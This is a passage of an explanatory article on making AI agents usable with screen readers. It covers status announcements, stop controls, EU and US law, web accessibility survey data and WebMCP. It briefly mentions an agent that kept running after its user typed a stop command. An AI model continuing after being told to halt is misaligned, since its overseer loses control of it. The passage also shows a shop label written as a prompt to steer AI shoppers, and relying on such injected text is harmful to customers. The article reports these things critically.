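| She presses Enter | Nothing stops | "Task stopped. 412 messages archived" |

Some screen readers would announce the first version as "clickable" and let the user simulate a mouse click, but she would have to find it first.

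The word "status" in the code makes the announcement *polite*, so the screen reader normally finishes what it is saying first. Developers can use "alert" instead to make the announcement *assertive*, which interrupts immediately and may cut off the rest of a sentence. Routine progress updates should be polite, because a user interrupted at every step couldn't read anything else while the agent worked. A warning such as "The agent is about to delete 300 messages permanently" justifies an interruption.

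A user has to reach an approval prompt to answer it, so announcing it is not enough. Many programs move the keyboard focus to the prompt automatically. If the focus lands on "Allow" while the user is typing an email, the next press of the space bar could approve the action, so the focus should start on the prompt's text or heading.

### What a conforming agent can still get wrong

Both versions of the message run the same "stopTask" instruction, and no criterion tests whether that instruction also ends the scripts the agent has started. The agent would still have carried on if Summer Yue had typed "STOP OPENCLAW" into a fully accessible text box.

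The criteria also don't limit how long it takes to reach a control. A stop button that comes after 60 other controls can pass, although a user pressing Tab three times a second needs 20 seconds to reach it.

The guidelines barely cover whether people can understand what they read. They include a criterion on reading level, but only at level AAA, which laws rarely require. A false report of success, or a plan that omits payroll notices, can meet every criterion if a screen reader can read it aloud.

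### Which agents EU law covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar control. Article 16 also requires providers to make these systems meet EU accessibility requirements. The provider is the firm that puts the system on the EU market under its own name, wherever that firm is based.

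But whether a system is "high-risk" depends on what it is for. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act doesn't define "agent". An agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. If the secretary worked in the EU, both articles would cover an agent that ranked applicants for a teaching job, but neither would cover one that tidied her inbox.

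The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a 12-month delay, which makes the new date August 2, 2028. No agent has to comply with either article yet.

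The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers a fixed list of consumer products and services, including computers and their operating systems, smartphones, banking, electronic communications, e-books and online shopping. Service firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt.

The table applies the wording of the two laws to some typical agents. Regulators and courts could read it differently.

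| Agent | AI Act, Articles 14 and 16 | European Accessibility Act |
|---|---|---|
| General agent that sorts its user's mail | Not covered | Not listed, though it may count as part of an email service or operating system |
| Agent that ranks job applicants | From December 2, 2027 | Not listed |
| Bank's agent that makes payments for customers | Not covered, unless it also assesses their creditworthiness | Since June 28, 2025 |
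| Shop's agent that takes orders | Not covered | Since June 28, 2025 |
| Agent built into a medical device | From August 2, 2028, if the device needs outside assessment | Not listed |

It is less clear whether the Accessibility Act covers a personal agent that buys from other firms' shops. The Act applies to online services that consumers use with a view to making a contract, which might describe the agent or only the shop.

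It is also unclear how much Article 16 adds. It requires accessibility "in accordance with" the Accessibility Act and an older directive on public bodies' websites and apps. If it only repeats duties under those laws, it adds none for a tool that ranks applicants for private employers, because neither law lists such tools. The AI Act's introductory text seems to support a broader reading, since it calls for full compliance by design.

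One AI Act duty does apply to consumer agents. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to tell people, in an accessible way, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The accessibility requirement covers only the notice, not the agent's controls.

### The US position

No US federal rule sets a technical accessibility standard for consumer agents. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers technology that federal agencies develop, buy or use. This gives vendors that want to sell agents to the government a reason to make them accessible, and their other customers may benefit. But Section 508 adopts version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, and the W3C did not add the criterion on status messages until version 2.1, so a web-based agent could meet version 2.0 without announcing to screen reader users that it had finished.

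The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has separate parts for public bodies and businesses. Under Title II, state and local governments must make their websites and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, including any provided through contractors. If a school district's website offered parents an agent for reporting absences, the rule would cover the agent even if a private company had built it.

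The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the first deadline, April 24, 2026, four days before it arrived. Public bodies serving 50,000 people or more now have until April 26, 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until April 26, 2028. The department cited limited money and staff, along with a congressman's warning that generative AI can't reliably make scientific and mathematical material accessible at scale.

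Title III forbids disability discrimination by businesses open to the public, but it has no equivalent technical rule. Palamountain (2026) describes work on one as "paused indefinitely". A disabled customer can still sue the maker of an agent she can't operate, though US courts disagree about whether Title III covers businesses that exist only online.

### The state of the web that agents work on

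The results of the largest regular survey of web accessibility got worse this year. For the survey, WebAIM, a US accessibility organisation, runs an automated checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WebAIM (2026) found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 in 2025. According to yearly figures listed by the web designer Matthias Ott, the share of pages with at least one detected failure of the guidelines rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, the first increase since 2020.

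Both figures are back to roughly their 2024 levels, so the setback amounts to about a year of lost progress. They also understate the problem, because an automated checker can detect a missing button name but not a wrong one. In the previous year's survey, WebAIM (2025) found empty buttons on 29.6% of home pages. Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors, the most of any category.

### Will sites built for agents help disabled people?

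Some people expect agents to improve accessibility where guidelines and lawsuits have made little progress. Many agents read the accessibility tree, as screen readers do. A shop that wants agents to buy from it therefore has a commercial reason to give its buttons names that software can read, which would also help blind customers.

Microsoft's Playwright MCP, a widely used tool that lets a model operate a browser, relies on the accessibility tree, as Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) explains. Google's page-testing tool Lighthouse now scores how well sites work for agents, partly by reusing its accessibility checks, according to Cerovac's *Will agentic browsing scoring actually help accessibility for people?* (2026). Cerovac thinks the scoring could encourage real accessibility, but only if the people doing the work understand it.

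Some design changes could help both agents and disabled users. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, built pairs of similar interfaces and redesigned one in each pair for agents, replacing cues that agents tend to miss, such as unlabelled icons and brief messages, with lasting, explicit ones. Success rates rose by up to 46 percentage points on some tasks, and people who tried the designs showed no observable loss of usability. Magnifier users also miss brief messages, so the changes might well help them, but finding no harm to users in general isn't evidence that disabled users benefit.

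Liu and colleagues recommend a single, explicit way to complete each task because alternatives can confuse agents. But disabled people often depend on alternatives, such as a keyboard shortcut for someone who can't drag a pointer.

Agents can also take in a whole page at once, whereas screen reader users need headings to navigate it. In *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People*, Zong and Elavsky (2026) criticise llms.txt, a convention for giving AI models a site's content as plain text, because it removes that structure. They also argue that site owners will have less reason to describe images in words as models get better at interpreting them directly. OpenAI's Operator already worked mainly from screenshots, so an unlabelled button with a clear icon might not have lost a shop any sales to Operator users.

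Developers could make pages worse for people to guide agents. ARIA is a set of code attributes that supply names, roles and states to the accessibility tree. If a shop changed a button's ARIA label from "Add to cart" to "Add to cart, the best choice for AI assistants acting for families", a blind customer would hear the whole label every time she reached the button. Adding more ARIA doesn't reliably improve access. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 for pages without it, though the pages with ARIA were also more complex.

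Giving agents a separate interface would create a larger divergence. WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, lets a website offer agents named actions, such as adding a product to a cart, so that agents don't have to find and press the button. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that Shopify made ten such tools available across its standard storefronts in August 2026, and that ChatGPT's desktop browser began using such tools the same month. Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the draft isn't a W3C standard.

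WebMCP could help a blind shopper by letting her agent fill a cart on a site whose buttons have no accessible names. But Shopify's checkout tool takes the customer to the checkout without completing the purchase. If she has to pay there herself, she may find the form inaccessible, because the shop no longer needed to fix it for agents.

It is too early to tell which effect will be stronger. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, says the investment could help accessibility, harm it or make little difference. WebAIM scanned its pages in February, before much of this year's growth in agent traffic. Shops would be a good place to look for a change in the next survey. They started with the most errors and drew 43.8% of agents' web traffic in June, according to security-company figures that Le Hegaret (2026) includes in *W3C and the State of the Web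 in the AI Era*.

### The proposed working group

Le Hegaret's paper, which the W3C's strategy team published in October, proposes an Agentic Web Working Group. The group's work would include agents' identity and permissions, and how WebMCP should relate to ordinary page code and ARIA. According to Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026), the paper also calls for the consortium's ARIA group to draft guidance against putting prompts for AI models in labels. Any group whose technology is used by agents would list what an agent needs to work reliably and what a person needs to stay safe and in control. The person's needs would take priority if the two conflict.

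The paper includes a draft declaration with the line "Accessibility for people comes first." It also calls for real human consent to consequential actions, and for people to be able to see what an agent did and undo it where possible. Accessibility.build welcomes the principles but objects that the parts on consent, handing control back to a person, forms and payments don't consider disabled users. For example, requiring human consent doesn't ensure that someone using a single switch has time to refuse.

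*Reflections from TPAC 2026* (De Vries, 2026), a W3C advisory board member's account of the consortium's annual meeting, reports broad consensus there for forming the group. The group's draft charter lists two W3C accessibility groups as partners to consult. Any standards the group produces would be voluntary unless a law adopted them, and US rules for public bodies currently rely on guidelines from 2018.
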